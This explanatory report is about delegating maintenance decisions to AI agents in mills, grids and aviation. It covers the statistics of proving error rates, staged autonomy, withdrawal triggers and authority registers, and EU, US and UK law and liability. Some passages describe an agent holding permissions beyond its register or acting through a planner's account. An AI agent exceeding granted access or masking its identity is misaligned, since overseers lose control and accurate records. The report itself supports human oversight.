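Nuclear plants have already delegated the sorting of equipment issue tickets to AI. POWER reports that each reactor generates 5,000 to 7,000 tickets a year, and that AI now receives, classifies and routes them at almost every US nuclear utility. The figures come from Bradley Fox, whose company sells such systems. The work looks clerical, and a clerk can easily move a ticket to another queue, but a repair is delayed if the software puts a serious fault in the low-priority queue. The plant should therefore apply the same standard to that choice as to any other decision to defer a repair.

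### Why deferral needs stronger proof than added work

Suppose an inspection costs $2,000, and finding a bearing that is about to fail saves the mill $380,000. An agent that orders 189 needless inspections for every useful one would then break even, if we ignore the damage that crews occasionally do during inspections.

Suppose the mill changes the bearing every 40 months at a cost of 20,000 dollars. Postponing the change by a month saves about 500 dollars, while a failure in that month costs an extra 380,000, so postponing is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 760. The agent therefore has to be right almost always when it postpones a repair, even though it can be wrong about nearly all the inspections it adds.

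The two decisions also produce different evidence. When the agent adds an inspection, a technician looks at the pump, and the mill soon learns whether the agent was right. A deferral cancels that visit, so if the pump keeps running, the mill learns only that the fault did not cause a failure this time.

This is why graduated autonomy can mislead a company about deferral. Suppose 1 in 200 of an agent's deferrals ends in failure, almost four times the break-even rate. The agent still has a 37% chance of making 200 deferrals without a failure. A manager who saw that clean record might well remove the approval step.

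Companies can still be right to defer work. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, cites figures showing that a major structural inspection took 4 million working hours for the Douglas DC-8 but only 66,000 for the much larger Boeing 747. Rajamani credits much of the improvement to shared industry guidance on scheduled maintenance, published at the end of the 1960s. Airlines had been doing a lot of work that safety did not depend on, and they needed a sound method for deciding what to drop.

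### Maintenance credit in aviation

Aviation now has a formal process, which regulators call maintenance credit, for letting monitoring replace a scheduled task. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes it in *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022). An airline takes credit when it relies solely on monitoring to judge whether a system is safe to fly, or to change how often or how thoroughly mechanics inspect it.

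Tyre pressure is a simple example. A mechanic can measure it with a gauge, or the airline can rely on a sensor in the wheel. Before the sensor reading can replace the gauge, several things have to happen:

- The company that holds the design approval, usually the manufacturer, classifies the monitored system by what would happen if it failed.
- It sets minimum standards for the data, including how often the sensor takes a reading and how long a gap is acceptable.
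- It obtains design approval for the monitoring system itself.
- The airline writes into its maintenance programme which systems it monitors and how it will use the data.
- The FAA authorises that use in the airline's operations specifications, the document that sets out what the airline may do.

A person still makes the decision. Anyone who uses monitoring data to declare a system safe must hold the appropriate mechanic's or repairman's certificate. Staff who lengthen or shorten inspection intervals may not need one, because they act under the airline's own certificate, but they do need training.

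If data are missing, the airline may have to go back to the manual task, so it needs to keep the skills for it. The FAA also forbids using monitoring in place of a required inspection item, which is a second person's check of work that could endanger the flight if done badly.

The more harm a failure could do, the stronger the evidence for delegating a decision must be. SAE's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025), a recommended practice from an engineering standards body, calls for a level of integrity that matches the effect a failure could have on the whole aircraft. It covers the entire system, from onboard equipment to ground computers, and includes a checklist. For engines, SAE's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* leaves the applicant and the regulator to agree on the integrity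 level and the safeguards. Neither the FAA nor SAE gives a single error rate that would justify every replacement.

Airlines face fewer demands when monitoring only adds work, and they need no FAA authorisation for extra tasks of their own that don't affect airworthiness. Rajamani explains that most existing monitoring functions entered service this way, because they saved money and did not affect safety. Getting credit was harder, partly because the monitoring is split between the aircraft and ordinary commercial computers on the ground.

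The FAA's circular is guidance, and airlines may propose other ways to comply with the rules. The circular is still a good model for the mill because it ties authority to one use of the data on one system and requires a plan for when the data stop. Airlines have an advantage over the mill because they operate many identical aircraft and repair shops regularly take the parts apart. Rajamani calls these teardown findings the most direct way to check whether the monitoring was right.

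Railways face the same issue with track inspection. A measuring train can record the distance between the rails and their alignment far more often than an inspector could, but the inspector may notice things the train doesn't measure, such as a blocked drain or a cracked fastening. Under aviation's approach, the railway could count the train's measurements as the alignment check but would still have to send someone to look at the drains.

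### From replay to limited action

The mill can collect evidence in stages, giving the agent more authority only after each stage has gone well.

Engineers first test the agent on past data, feeding it old readings one day at a time without showing it anything that happened later, and compare its recommendations with what followed. This shows whether the agent would have caught known failures. It shows much less about whether the agent can safely defer work, because when a bearing was replaced on time, nobody knows when it would have failed. The records do show what happened to jobs that planners postponed, but planners mostly postponed the ones that looked safe.

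Next, the agent runs silently, receiving live data and recording recommendations that the maintenance staff don't see. The planner's choices therefore stay independent, and the engineers can compare them with the agent's. Silent running also tests deferral without putting anyone at risk. Whenever the agent would have postponed a bearing change, the crew changes the bearing anyway, and a technician examines the old one and estimates, imperfectly, how much longer it would have lasted.

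In the advice stage, the planner sees the recommendations, so the mill learns whether they are useful and how often people reject them. The mill can no longer treat the planner's agreement as independent evidence, because the planner may be following the agent.

After that, the agent prepares the change in the live system and a person approves it. This tests things that advice doesn't, such as whether the agent attaches the order to the right pump. In one version, which Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent creates a pending record that someone can correct before it takes effect. A clean track record at this stage reflects the work of both the agent and the planner, since the planner has rejected some of the bad deferrals.

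Finally, the agent acts alone within fixed limits. The mill might let it postpone work by up to a month on pumps that have a standby and whose failure can't injure anyone. Such a failure costs about $100,000, so the break-even chance of failure rises from 1 in 760 to 1 in 160. Limiting the agent to these pumps therefore reduces the amount of evidence the mill needs.

Cases outside the limits go back to a person. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always stops for a person to decide, from escalation, where the agent decides when to ask for help. Escalation works for an unclear work order, but a risky deferral needs a checkpoint because the agent may be confidently wrong and not ask for help.

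Industry already moves in roughly this order. POWER reports that at the CERAWeek energy conference in March 2026, Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric argued for starting with advice and then handing over one control loop at a time. Cody Falcon of ABB estimated that about 80% of the company's clients are at level one or two on a scale from zero (full manual control) to five (a plant that runs unattended). He believes the obstacle is operators' lack of trust, not the technology. Both companies sell automation, however, and the error rates in published tests of maintenance agents suggest that operators have good reason to move slowly.

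### The rule of three

How many correct decisions are enough? If an agent's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes n decisions without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of making 3,000 decisions without an error, and an agent with a higher error rate has a smaller chance. After 3,000 decisions with no errors, the mill can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, n decisions without an error put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

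The mill needs to show that fewer than 1 in 760 deferrals ends in failure, so it needs about 2,280 deferrals without a failure. For the pumps with a standby, about 480 would be enough. If the agent proposes six deferrals a day, reaching 2,280 takes 380 working days, or about a year and a half.

With one error in 3,000 decisions, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the mill would need roughly 4,700 decisions in total to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. Engineers must choose the number of decisions before the test starts, because if they restart the count after every error, even a poor agent will eventually have a perfect run. If they change the agent to fix an error, however, they do have to restart the count, because the earlier decisions came from different software.

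The 3,000 decisions also have to be representative of the ones the agent will make later. Suppose 60 of them concern machines that are about to fail and the other 2,940 concern healthy ones. If the agent gets everything right, the upper limit on its overall error rate is 1 in 1,000, but the upper limit on the share of failing machines it misses is about 1 in 20. Success at ordering inspections also provides no evidence about how well the agent decides when to defer maintenance.

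Repeated decisions about the same machine provide less evidence than decisions about different machines. If the 3,000 decisions include 100 for each of 30 pumps, and an error tends to recur on the same pump, the evidence is closer to 30 independent cases. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 10%. A mill with few machines would have to pool its results with other plants that use the same software on similar pumps.

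Someone also has to know the right answer for each case. Decisions that nobody checked should be left out of the count rather than treated as correct.

### Why counting can't prove a rare shutdown

The rule of three can show that an AI rarely asks to stop a healthy pump. Showing that it makes fewer than one false stop request in 10,000 hourly checks requires 30,000 checks without one. A company with 100 pumps collects those in 12.5 days, but it should wait much longer because consecutive readings from one pump are not independent and two weeks don't include every season or load.

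Showing that the AI stops a pump when it should is harder, because the same 100 pumps would take about 300 years to produce 3,000 real emergencies. Even ten years without a missed stop would cover only about 100 emergencies, which would put the upper limit on the rate of missed stops at 3%, much higher than the failure rate of the pump's conventional trip.

Simulation can supply more cases. Engineers build a model of the pump, simulate thousands of faults, and record whether the AI requests a stop in time. They can include combinations too dangerous to create in a real plant, such as a failing bearing during a loss of power. The result applies only to the faults in the model. An AI could pass every one of 3,000 simulated cases and still miss 5% of real faults if those faults were of kinds that nobody thought to simulate.

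Fault injection tests the real equipment by deliberately introducing a fault. A technician can disconnect a sensor, delay the data, or feed the monitoring system a recording from a damaged bearing. On a test rig, engineers can install a bearing with a machined flaw and run it until it fails. These tests can reveal failures that a simulation may leave out, such as a stop request that never reaches the controller. But each test takes time to set up, so engineers will have dozens of results rather than thousands.

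Simulation and fault injection together can expose many weaknesses and give engineers good reason to reject an AI, but they can't show how often it will miss a fault nobody has foreseen. This is another reason for the mill to keep the conventional trip and calculate risk as if the AI did not exist.

### When to withdraw authority

Evidence about an agent goes out of date when the machines, the data or the software change. The mill should decide in advance which changes reduce the agent's authority, and have the system apply the reduction automatically.

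| Trigger | Sign | What the agent loses | What it takes to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Readings leave the tested range, or technicians' findings stop matching the forecasts | Deferral and derating on the affected machines | A new test on recent data |
| New equipment | A different pump or bearing type, or a major rebuild | All independent action on that machine | Silent running on the new equipment |
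| Sensor loss | No valid reading for ten minutes | Deferral, and stop requests based on that sensor | A repaired and tested sensor, and a check of every postponed job |
| Rising override rate | Ten or more refusals in 80 reviews, when four is normal | Independent action on that type of decision | An explanation for the refusals, and a correction if the agent was wrong |
| Changed software | A new model, prompt or tool | All independent action | The stored test cases again, then silent running |

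The override limit allows for chance variation in refusals. If the planner normally refuses 5% of recommendations and reviews 80 a week, four refusals are typical, but ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks. The cause of such a rise may be the agent, a new planner or an unusual production schedule. The mill can restore the approval step first and investigate afterwards, because an unnecessary week of approvals takes only some of the planner's time.

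The agent can keep its authority to order inspections after most of the triggers in the table. Losing a sensor makes an inspection more useful, and an unnecessary one does little harm. The weekly limit prevents a faulty agent from filling the crew's schedule.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a company can move an agent back from supervised action to advice without reassessing its capability. This is valuable because it makes withdrawal quick. But if the cause is drift or new equipment, the agent may no longer be able to do what it could do in the original test, so the mill has to test it again before restoring its authority.

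### Who grants authority and keeps the record

At the mill, the maintenance manager should grant authority for decisions where a mistake could only cost money. If a mistake could injure someone, a safety engineer should also have to agree. The supplier can provide test results but shouldn't grant authority, because it gains from wider use of its product.

A reliability engineer should review each grant of authority every month and after every trigger. The engineer should not have chosen the agent or have a savings target that depends on it. Any planner or operator on shift should be able to withdraw authority immediately, without giving a reason first. Restoring authority should require the same signatures as granting it.

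The mill also needs one register that lists every decision the agent may make. An entry for the pumps with a standby might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Postpone a planned bearing change |
| Machines | 40 named pumps, each with a working standby and none able to injure anyone if it fails |
| Limits | One month in total, counted from the original date; no more than three postponed jobs at a time |
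| Software | The exact version of the model, prompt and tools |
| Evidence | 500 bearings removed on schedule at six mills and examined; all would have lasted another month |
| Granted by | The maintenance manager, by name, for six months |
| Reviewed by | The reliability engineer, by name, every month |
| If authority ends | Every postponed job returns to its original date, and the planner gets a list of those already overdue |

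The 500 bearings are enough to satisfy the rule of three for these pumps if the six mills run the pumps under similar conditions. If an entry named only a committee or a department, there would be nobody to call when the evidence turned out to be wrong.

The plant's records administrator should keep the register and its old versions, so that an investigator can find out what the agent was allowed to do on the day of a failure. The agent should be able to read the register but not edit it. Once a month, the administrator and an IT specialist should compare the register with the permissions on the agent's user account. If the account allows the agent to release work orders and the register does not, IT should remove that permission the same day, and the reliability engineer should check whether the agent has already used it.

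## What laws and official guidance require of human oversight

The mill can choose which decisions to delegate to the agent, within limits set by law. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to provide human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Older safety laws require companies to keep dangerous equipment in good repair, whether a planner or software sets the maintenance dates.

### When a maintenance system is high-risk

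A maintenance system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two main ways. First, it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Second, product law may require an independent body to assess the safety of the AI as a product, or of the product in which it is a safety component.

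Both routes depend on what counts as a safety component. The EU rewrote the definition in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

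A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new classification as narrower. That is true of the purpose test, because the supplier states the purpose and can market its product as a way to cut costs. The failure test doesn't depend on the stated purpose, so an agent sold to save money may still be a safety component if wrongly deferring maintenance could injure someone.

The word "property" also widens the definition, since nearly every condition monitor is meant to prevent damage to a machine. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow the definition for infrastructure. To qualify, the AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the company using it must be one its government has formally identified as critical. The draft excludes safety components in nuclear energy production,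 which come under nuclear law.

The draft is hard to apply to maintenance. It counts AI that detects worn parts as having a safety function if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to harm. But it says predictive maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines are not high-risk. The pipeline tool doesn't control safety functions, and existing safety systems work independently of it. The road tool is only one of several precautions. The practical test therefore seems to be whether anything else would prevent the harm if the AI missed the fault.

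The European Commission is less consistent about human approval. It states that human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the Annex III list, and that a supplier can't avoid high-risk status just by requiring a person's approval. Yet its examples of systems that are not high-risk include software that finds anomalies in power-grid data for an operator to check. It classifies another anomaly detector, which supports decisions about grid stability and shutdowns, as high-risk, even though people make those decisions too.

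The general rule is the better guide, because approval can become routine even when the software works the same way as before. The draft also treats linked AI agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by selling the forecasting and scheduling agents separately.

### A pump, a transformer and an automatic stop

The monitor on the mill's pump is probably not high-risk. Papermaking isn't on the Annex III list, although a mill that also heats the nearby town could be covered for its heating business. The pump is machinery under EU product law, but an ordinary water pump doesn't need an independent assessment.

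Even if its decisions about the pump are not high-risk, the mill's maintenance agent could count as high-risk because of how it assigns work. Annex III also covers AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, so an agent that gives difficult repairs to the technicians with the best records might qualify.

A monitor for a power-grid transformer is a closer case, because electricity supply is on the list and transformer oil can catch fire. Suppose the monitor measures gases dissolved in the oil and tells engineers when to service the transformer. If protective relays disconnect a faulty transformer regardless of what the monitor reports, and engineers still take oil samples on a fixed schedule, the monitor resembles the gas-pipeline tool and is probably not high-risk. If the company stops taking samples because it trusts the monitor, a missed fault is more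 likely to end in a fire, and the case for high-risk status is much stronger.

Such a change can also shift legal responsibility. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of the provider, the company that put the system on the market. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A grid company should therefore read the supplier's terms before it replaces oil samples with a forecast.

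A learned model that stops a machine to protect people is clearly a safety component. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for new machines, requires independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A model that keeps learning in the plant would therefore be high-risk. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model that stopped learning before delivery, the only kind the technical guidance on AI in safety functions provides for.

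At the mill, by contrast, the AI only sends a stop request to save the bearing, and the conventional trip protects people, so the AI is unlikely to be a safety component. That could change if the pump cooled a hot process, because a false stop would then be dangerous.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 sets out the human oversight that the provider of a high-risk system must make possible. Article 26 covers the deployer, which here is the operating company. The table also includes the Act's related duty to build in logging.

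| Subject | Provider | Operating company |
|---|---|---|
| People | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign people who have the competence, training, authority and support they need |
| Understanding | Enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Follow the instructions for use and monitor the system |
| Intervention | Enable them to ignore, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state | Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if the system may present a serious risk |
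| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Workers | – | Inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work |

Article 14 lets the provider build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the operating company to carry out. A provider could therefore write in its instructions that a planner must review every deferral. The operating company has to follow those instructions, even if the planner doesn't have time to review every deferral properly. Before buying the system, the company should ask how many reviews the instructions require and how long the provider expects each one to take.

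A stop function halts a maintenance agent but doesn't reverse the deferrals the agent has already made, so the safe state should include restoring the original repair dates.

These articles cover three of the five conditions for a real check set out earlier: competence, authority and some access to evidence. They don't expressly require enough time for each review, or protect the bonus of a planner who stops a machine as a precaution. A regulator could argue that the "support" required by Article 26 includes time.

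The mill still has one duty if its agent is not high-risk. Article 4 requires companies that use any AI system to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, so the mill has to take measures but doesn't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding.

### The new dates and the special treatment of machinery

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

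| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI covered by most other product laws, originally due on 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation to apply |
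| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

Older systems may be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A transformer monitor first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale years later without the oversight features in Article 14. The exemption may be less useful for a maintenance agent, because replacing its language model could count as a significant change.

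The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Eurogip, a French occupational-safety body, says manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

This change leaves a gap in oversight. The articles that the Omnibus says the new machinery requirements must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26. The manufacturer of a press with an AI safety stop will have to make human oversight possible, but unless lawmakers add more, no equivalent AI rule will require the factory to assign a competent person with the authority to intervene. The factory's general duties as an employer still apply, but they don't specifically cover overseeing AI.

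The Machinery Regulation already sets some rules for machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy. These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct them at any time to keep them safe. The rules apply from January 2027, well before the deadline for the additional AI requirements.

The Regulation covers new machines, so it doesn't require the mill to rebuild its old pump. But the mill may take on the manufacturer's duties if it modifies a machine, physically or through software, in a way that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard requiring new protection. An engineer should check this before connecting an AI stop request to a cooling pump, because a false stop could be such a hazard.

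Whether something counts as a "safety component" can also differ between laws. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the draft guidelines give the term its own meaning in the AI Act, independent of the definitions in product laws. A manufacturer therefore has to check each definition separately.

### Aviation's position

The Omnibus keeps aviation under its own rules too. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it has to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. This wording is weaker than that for machinery, which requires a consistent level of protection, but aviation already has a strict approval system.

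The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach on how authority is divided between the person and the AI. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, level 1 AI assists a person, and level 2 AI works with a person as a team. Level 2 AI may make and carry out some decisions, but a person directs or supervises it and can override it. Level 3 covers more advanced automation, for which the paper gives no detailed guidance. EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed AI rules in November 2025.

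Under this scheme, software that helps a mechanic find corrosion is at level 1. Software that postponed an inspection by itself, with nobody able to step in, would be at level 3, where airlines have the least guidance. The formal process for replacing a scheduled task with monitoring would still apply.

### The joint guidance on industrial AI

The guidance that CISA published in December 2025 with Australia's cyber agency and other partners covers operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It is more practical than the AI Act, but it is voluntary and does not override existing law.

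One of its examples is a fictional company considering AI to predict failures of an industrial generator. The company wants 30 days' warning, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The assessment also lists reliable detection and few false alarms as goals, but the only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early.

That omission is serious because a missed fault could let the generator fail with people beside it, and a company that judges the system by lower maintenance costs has a reason to defer work. The generator's assessment should also have listed missed failures and wrongful deferrals, and set a limit for each. Elsewhere, the guidance does tell companies to find out how often their AI misses real faults.

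For systems that only give advice, CISA suggests putting the recommendations through the company's existing process for approving changes. When AI directly influences control, a problem can grow before an operator notices it, so CISA advises companies to limit such control unless there is a human in the loop. It also advises them to use safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to create points where a person can intervene.

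This advice works for deferring maintenance but not for a turbine's overspeed trip, which has to act before anyone could approve it. The guidance partly allows for this, because it treats conventional safety systems as a separate technology from the learned models it mainly addresses.

The guidance is firmest on language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. At the mill, a language model can therefore draft the bearing's work order but shouldn't decide whether the pump is safe to keep running. A deferral is harder to judge when it looks like routine scheduling but leaves a dangerous fault in place.

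CISA recommends keeping a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, and training staff to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses. It also recommends that companies negotiate a contractual right to switch AI features off, and that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

The advice on logging would help most after an accident. A company should record the AI's inputs and outputs, with the time of each, under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. If the agent instead postpones the bearing job through the planner's account, the record will wrongly show that the planner made the decision.

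CISA also recommends defining roles in advance to avoid confusion about liability after an incident. But a company could comply on paper with CISA's principle that "humans are responsible for functional safety" by naming a planner who has no power to refuse the agent's recommendations.

### Maintenance duties that apply with or without AI

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management standard applies to processes with large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals. It covers many refineries but usually not a paper mill's water pump. Its mechanical integrity section covers pumps, pressure vessels, piping, alarms, sensors and emergency shutdown systems.

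The employer must inspect and test this equipment as often as the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice require, and more often if experience shows the need. AI can therefore schedule an inspection earlier without much difficulty. The employer needs an engineering justification to postpone one beyond the usual interval, and a forecast with untested error rates would be a weak justification.

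The standard is stricter once someone has found a defect that puts equipment outside its acceptable limits. The employer must correct the defect before using the equipment again, or correct it in a safe and timely manner while taking the steps needed to keep operation safe. If an agent defers the repair of a leaking pump seal, for instance, the company needs interim protection even if a planner has approved the deferral.

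Each inspection record must include the date, the equipment, the results and the name of the person who did the work. The company must also have a written procedure for managing changes to technology, equipment and procedures. Giving an agent authority to reschedule inspections would probably count as such a change, so the company should assess the effect on safety before it alters the agent's permissions.

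In Britain, the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers to keep work equipment "in efficient working order and in good repair". If wear could make equipment dangerous, the employer must also have it inspected at suitable intervals and record the results. Companies may use condition monitoring to plan this work.

British courts have strictly interpreted the duty to maintain equipment. In *Stark v Post Office*, decided in 2000 under an earlier version of the regulations, part of a postman's front brake broke and threw him from his bicycle. The Court of Appeal held that his employer had breached its duty, even though a routine inspection would not have revealed the defect. On that interpretation, an employer whose equipment became dangerous would be in breach even if its AI had forecast that the equipment would last another six months.

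The American and British rules set few requirements for how the company makes its maintenance decisions. They are therefore harder to evade than the AI Act, because they apply even if the software is not high-risk and the supplier calls it a planning tool. But they give a planner no specific right to see the agent's evidence or override its decisions.

### How much review is enough

None of these texts specifies how long a review should take, how many cases one person may handle, or what share of errors a reviewer must catch. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. This flexibility makes sense because a grease check doesn't need the same review as a decision to defer turbine maintenance. But it also lets a company claim compliance when a trained planner with formal authority spends a few seconds on each recommendation.

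Testing reviewers with planted errors would be more useful than requiring a fixed number of minutes per review, since a planner can look at a bad summary for 15 minutes without finding the mistake. An authority could require a company to show the test result and explain why it is good enough given the possible harm. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these guidelines could include such a test.

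### Whether deferral is a safety function

The draft guidelines cover software that detects the need for maintenance, but do not directly address software that postpones it. Under a literal reading, a transformer monitor that requests an extra inspection might be classified as having a safety function, while an agent that cancels the inspection could avoid that classification if its stated purpose is cost control.

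The best argument against treating deferral as a safety function is that separate protective relays can still disconnect the transformer if the agent wrongly postpones a repair. The European Commission tells companies to take such back-ups into account. Without some limit on what counts as a safety function, nearly all scheduling software in an electricity company could become high-risk, including software that books routine cleaning.

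But a back-up, such as a relay that cuts power to a transformer, doesn't cancel the risk that deferring maintenance adds, because every extra emergency is another chance for the back-up to fail. Some failures also have no automatic protection, such as the collapse of a corroded platform after an agent has postponed its inspection.

Postponing a maintenance task should therefore count as a safety function when the task protects people and the remaining safeguards don't keep the risk within the company's limit. The failure test in the new definition supports this reading, because a malfunctioning agent could endanger people whatever its stated purpose. The rules would still not cover booking routine cleaning.

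The European Commission wrote its draft before the Omnibus changed the definition, so the final version may treat maintenance differently. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Until then, a grid company that lets software postpone safety inspections should record whether it considers the system high-risk and why, and which safeguard would catch a fault the software missed.

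## Who is liable when an automated maintenance decision goes wrong

A regulator can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but the fine doesn't compensate an injured technician or cover lost production. Liability for those losses is determined by contract, negligence and product liability law. As of December 2026, no published judgment appears to concern a maintenance decision made by AI. Older cases about machines, software and automation are the best guide, though courts may not follow them exactly.

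At the mill, a claim could involve five parties: the operating company, the software supplier, the integrator that connected the software to the mill's systems, the pump manufacturer, and the planner or operator who handled the decision.

### A needless shutdown

Suppose the AI requests a stop, the control system shuts down a healthy pump, and the mill loses 40,000 dollars of production. Nobody gets hurt and nothing breaks. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, which is hard to recover without a contract.

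In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1972, a contractor cut the power cable to a steelworks. The steel company recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but nothing for the batches it couldn't make while the power was off. The US Supreme Court also limited liability in *East River v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about faulty turbines on oil tankers. It held that the maker of a commercial product has no duty in tort, the law of civil wrongs, to prevent the product from damaging only itself.

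The mill therefore has to rely on its contracts. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), the leading English case on lost profits, a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to make a new one, and the mill stood idle. Its owners could not recover their lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect that the delay would keep the mill idle. A supplier of software that can stop pumps can hardly claim that it had no reason to expect lost production, so it will usually rely on a clause that excludes liability for it.

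| Party | Legal ground | Proof needed | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Breach of contract, if customers receive their paper late | A missed delivery date | A clause excusing events beyond its control, which fits its own software poorly |
| Software supplier | Breach of contract | The software fell short of what the supplier promised, and this caused the stop | The software only gave advice; the contract excludes or caps the loss |
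| Integrator | Breach of contract | It connected the wrong sensor or set the wrong limit | It followed the mill's specification |
| Pump maker | Warranty | A built-in sensor was faulty | The mill changed the settings |
| Operator | Carelessness at work, though employers rarely sue | The operator ignored a clear instruction | There was no time to check the request |

Breach is often the hardest part to prove. The AI in the earlier example makes about 0.9 false stop requests a year, so a single false stop may show only that the software is imperfect. A guarantee of no more than two false requests a year would give the mill something to enforce. Even then, software that averages 0.9 a year would exceed the limit by chance in about 6% of years.

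### The EU Product Liability Directive

Different rules apply when someone is injured. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The previous directive, from 1985, left unclear whether software was a product.

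Information alone is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A software supplier might argue that a maintenance recommendation is also just information, but this argument is weak if an agent changes the schedule itself. It is not much stronger for a forecast, because the mill buys software that processes its data, and any error arises in that processing.

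Anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own brand counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable for harm to people, but not for money its customer loses. This also applies to a company that develops software for its own use, so the mill could be liable as a manufacturer if its own engineers built the agent.

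An integrator can also become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's consent and then puts it into service. Giving an advisory tool the power to postpone safety inspections could count as a substantial modification, because it changes the tool's purpose and increases the risk. A data port on the pump doesn't by itself make the pump's maker responsible for the agent.

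The Directive covers some of the losses from a pump failure but leaves out most of the mill's own.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The technician's injury, medical bills and lost wages | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| The technician's own van, used for both work and family | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | If national law allows it |
| The mill's pump and building | No, because they are used only for professional purposes |
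| Lost production | No, because it is pure economic loss or follows from damage to business property |
| Deleted maintenance records | No, because they are professional data |

Only people can claim, although an insurer that has paid an injured worker may be able to take over the worker's claim.

### Defects, updates and evidence

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, a court must also consider whether it failed to do so. A technician injured after a monitor missed a bearing fault could argue that the monitor failed in this way. One miss wouldn't prove that the monitor was defective, because a detector that catches 90% of faults will miss some even when it works as described. The technician would have a stronger case if the supplier had advertised a 99% detection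 rate or had never tested the software on that type of pump.

Labelling the software "advisory only" gives the supplier limited protection. According to the Directive's explanatory recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes how people operate machinery when their concentration lapses. A planner who approves the sixtieth recommendation of the day without reading it properly is just as foreseeable.

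Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the supplier sends out an update in March that raises the vibration limit, and the software misses a fault in April, the supplier can't avoid liability by showing that the software worked well in January. However, the supplier isn't responsible for a flaw that remained only because the mill didn't install an update.

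The technician still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link, although the companies hold most of the evidence. If the technician presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that are not being sued.

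The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
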